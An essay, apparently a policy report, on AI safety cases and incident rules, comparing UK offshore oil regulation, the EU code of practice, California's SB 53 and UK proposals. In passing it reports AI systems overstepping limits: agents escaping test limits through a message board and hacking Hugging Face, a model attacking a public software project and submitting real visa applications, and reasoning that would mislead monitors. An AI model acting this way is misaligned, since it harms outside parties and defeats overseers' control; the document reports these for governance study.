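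Hazard analysis can fill that last gap. In the Structured What-If Technique, which Ziosi and colleagues include among the standard methods, a team uses a list of guide words to ask "what if" about each part of a system. A team planning cyber tests could have asked what would happen if an exercise had no permitted solution, or if the model was wrongly told in a prompt that there was no internet access. Asking these questions doesn't require understanding how Mythos 5 reasons, and either would have been a reason to block outside connections or watch them in real time. The team would probably not have predicted that the model would explain away the evidence of a real target, but it could still have limited the damage.

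A fuller hazard analysis can help with unprecedented behaviour by identifying dangerous conditions. It helps less when the behaviour also defeats the safeguards, as when Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled Anthropic's monitors.

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. They argue that a safety case is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that it may create a false sense of safety because it can't rule out unknown risks. But no other kind of assessment can rule them out either, and a safety case's author can reduce the false sense of safety by stating that K is unsupported.

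### A case for the whole system

Habli and colleagues start from how people will use the AI. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has four linked parts. The first, on ethics, weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness and justifies the trade-offs to the people affected. The second, on the system, covers the hazards of the whole product or service and protections such as backups, monitoring and human oversight. The third applies York's AMLAS method to models trained for one purpose, and the fourth covers general-purpose models, with evidence from capability tests, audits and red teams.

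One of their examples is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It might recommend giving a patient with high blood pressure a drug that raises it further. Doctors can identify that hazard, and engineers can then penalise the model for such recommendations during training. An engineer testing the model alone might miss the hazard, because the same recommendation could save a different patient.

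The wider system can also protect against behaviour that nobody predicted. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft prescriptions, separate software could reject any dose outside the safe range for the patient, whatever caused the model to write it. The software would not stop a normal dose of the wrong drug, so the hospital would still need a pharmacist or some other check.

This works only if someone can say where the system ends. A developer that sells access to its model for almost any purpose can't write the system part for every customer. A customer can write that part but can't see how the model works. The English health service's two safety cases show one way to divide the job, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list the dependencies between companies that reuse and modify one another's AI systems. The boundary is harder to draw when an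 agent has internet access. In UK AISI's test, the wider system came to include a public software project whose maintainer had never agreed to take part.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would prefer companies to focus on publishing the evidence about risk rather than on making a safety case. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) proposes reports that compile the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and gaps in what the company knows. Independent reviewers would see the full report and say whether the company had removed anything important from the public version. The report would not need to state how large the risk is.

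Greenblatt mainly objects that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Leveson makes the same complaint about other industries. Greenblatt thinks AI companies would make the problem worse because they probably wouldn't stop if they failed to produce a good case, and would press their staff to produce one that made the company look good. Risk reports would face some of this pressure too, but their writers would at least have instructions to present the strongest arguments on both sides.

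The post also presents the serious counterargument that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and that companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. If a company must argue that its system is safe and cannot, people have a reason to demand that it stop, whereas if it only has to report evidence, finding no sign of danger may look like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects companies to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. As a compromise, a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

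Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt is describing what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", which safety engineers themselves have long criticised. This answers the claim that safety cases and evidence-gathering are alternatives, but not the prediction about how companies will behave. The Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to gather evidence about risk, and the people who prepared it still assumed that the aircraft was safe.

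Anthropic's reports come close to Greenblatt's compromise, since they disclose weaknesses and argue for conclusions. The conclusions have proved useful because they gave METR specific claims to dispute. If Anthropic had published only the evidence, METR would have had to guess what Anthropic thought it proved.

Risk reports also need a list of risks. Anthropic organised its February report around particular catastrophic risks, and a commentary on it, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that some were conspicuously missing. It proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain why it left out each risk, including any that another major lab covers in its own documents. The section couldn't cover risks that nobody had thought of, but readers could see which known risks Anthropic had left out and challenge its reasons.

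## Laws that require a safety case to be reopened

A company could publish a "Risks Not Considered" section and carry on as before. But the operator of a British offshore oil platform needs a regulator to accept its safety case before it starts production, and again before it makes an important change. In late 2026, developers of frontier AI in Europe and California had to send or publish risk documents, but no authority had to accept them before people used the model.

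### Offshore oil and gas

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator of a production platform to submit its safety case at least six months before starting up. For oil and gas, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and a government minister jointly decide whether to accept it.

The safety case must demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, which makes the completeness claim K a legal duty. Another clause requires the operator to show only what is reasonable to expect at the time of submission, so the list may turn out to be incomplete without anyone having broken the law.

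An operator planning a "material change" must normally submit a revised case at least three months beforehand and wait for acceptance. Moving a production platform to a new location always counts as material. Drilling another well does not count, because the operator notifies the authority of that separately. For other changes, *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, by the industry's trade association, OEUK, quotes the official test, which is roughly whether the change affects the basis on which the authority accepted the original case. New management arrangements can qualify, as can new equipment. The operator makes the first judgement, and has an obvious interest in deciding that a change is not material.

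Even if nothing changes, the operator must review the whole safety case at least every five years. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* asks operators to take account of new knowledge and suggests including staff in the review who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case. HSE can also order a review, and is most likely to do so when it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation.

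The operator must also respond to new dangers before the five years are up. When one of its activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, suspend the activity if necessary, and tell the authority within 24 hours of acting. It must also report an immediate risk of a major accident without delay, even if no accident follows.

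Production can continue during a routine review. But if the authority orders a revision and then rejects what the operator submits, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation may not operate until the suspension ends. The authority can also prohibit operation by notifying the operator that its measures against major accidents are insufficient. The operator can appeal, but the decision stays in force during the appeal, so the installation stays closed. Waymo, by contrast, kept its cars running at school times while regulators asked whether its recall had worked.

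A three-month wait would be awkward for an AI developer. A developer that finished a new version every month would have three more ready by the time the authority accepted the first. The authority can shorten the wait, and accepting specified changes in advance, as in the FDA's change plans, would exempt routine updates from it. A model that becomes more dangerous without any change by its developer is harder to deal with. This can happen when somebody publishes a tool that raises the model's hacking score. The offshore duty to act on increased risk comes closest to covering this case, but it applies only to increases caused by the operator's own activities.

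### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must still comply with the Act by other means.

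Under the code, every signatory must assess four risks: help with CBRN weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, past incidents, near misses and experience with similar models. They then consider what could cause each risk, including the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as disregard for the law) and the tools it can use. They must also test the model in an open-ended way for unexpected behaviour, a requirement that METR included in a 2025 outline of a safety framework.

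This search is much broader than the one the cyber inability template calls for. But following a process does not show that the list is complete, as with the infusion pumps.

The company sends its findings to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report before it places the model on the market, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) explains. In the report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risks and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. These conditions work like the triggers on a defeater card.

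The company must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include further training, a new tool, a change in how people use the model, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the company plans the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Otherwise, it must finish within a "reasonable" time. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

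A serious incident or near miss is another trigger, even if it involved a similar model from another company. It may be the most useful trigger for hazards that nobody listed. UK AISI found no harm from Mythos 5's attack on the software project, but the attack could still give other developers reason to reconsider their own reports.

The developer judges whether the risk is still acceptable. If it decides otherwise, it must add protections or restrict or withdraw the model. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. The developer does not have to pause while the Commission decides.

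Incident reports have firmer deadlines. The law firm BCLP lists deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies have ten days to report a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that companies with an unfinished investigation must still report what they know and record what is missing.

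The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic did not find the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, so an August report would have met a deadline like this. The code requires companies to monitor news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems. But Anthropic found that incident in its own transcripts, and a company that seldom searches its transcripts will find few incidents to report.

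### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, review the framework at least once a year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must also publish a summary of its risk assessment.

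The state does not approve any of these documents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to suspend a model.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, because most of its categories require that somebody has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

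A breach in July 2026 fell outside this definition. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the MP Chi Onwurah to the UK's AI minister, describes how OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

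A regulator who hears only about injuries learns very slowly. If one escape in 200 hurts somebody, there is a 61% chance that the regulator will have received no report after 100 escapes. If near misses counted, the first escape would be reportable. GovAI recommends including them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious ones. It also suggests trialling legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which seems sensible because much of the evidence is in their own records.

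Other developers may learn of an incident late even when it is reported. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, state officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. The Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If other developers relied on the yearly reports, they might not hear about a hazard found in January until nearly a year later.

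*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, treats SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking it. Singer and colleagues argue that early choices will affect how well this works, especially which companies the rules cover, how detailed the frameworks have to be, and how officials sort through incident reports. They also want stronger evaluation in California and more assurance that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

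The level of detail in a company's framework may matter most, because a company can hardly break a vague promise. If the company promises only to investigate unusual behaviour, the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce. It would be easy to check whether the company had kept a promise to reassess a model within 14 days of any unauthorised entry into an outside system.

The Carnegie study is mainly a guide to putting the law into practice, so it is not evidence that the law reduces risk. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so readers may have some reason to be cautious about its generally favourable view of the law.

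Federal rules were less settled. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice version of a US government form, found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process. The incident practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

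### What British MPs have proposed

The UK has no frontier AI equivalent of its offshore regulations. UK AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

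The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework and made recommendations on each. The framework lacks requirements for safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Offshore operators already face all three kinds of rule. The committee also found insufficient controls on training and on use inside companies before release. A safety case submitted just before release would come too late to prevent an escape during earlier testing.

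The committee also suggests that the country may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks. Such a duty would apply even to hazards nobody had listed. A developer could still argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, so courts or regulators would have to decide how hard it should have looked.

These are all proposals, and a committee cannot make law. The government normally replies within two months. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI safety (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. He called the principles the start of a conversation and did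 not propose a specific legal power to halt a model.

### Who can stop the system during a review

| Rules | What triggers a review | Who judges it | How fast | May operation continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore regulations | A material change, five years since the last review, or an order | The operator reviews; the authority accepts or rejects material changes | Three months' notice of a change; 24 hours to report action against increased risk | Yes in a routine review, but the change must wait; no if the authority suspends the case or prohibits operation |
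| EU code | A weakened justification, a planned change, or six months for the most capable models | The developer, with the Commission able to intervene under the AI Act | Before a planned change, otherwise in a "reasonable" time; incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Yes, unless the developer finds the risk unacceptable or the Commission acts |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model, and a yearly review of the framework; an incident requires a report but no new assessment | The developer | At release for a model; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Yes; the law contains no power to halt |
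| UK committee's proposals | None in force | Independent verification proposed | No legal deadline | Yes at present; a power to halt proposed |

A British power to halt a model would be weaker than HSE's power over a platform. HSE can shut down the platform itself, but the committee notes that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Ministers might be able to stop a company from supplying British customers, but the same model could keep running elsewhere. Once a model's weights were public, ministers could no longer stop it, and the committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards.
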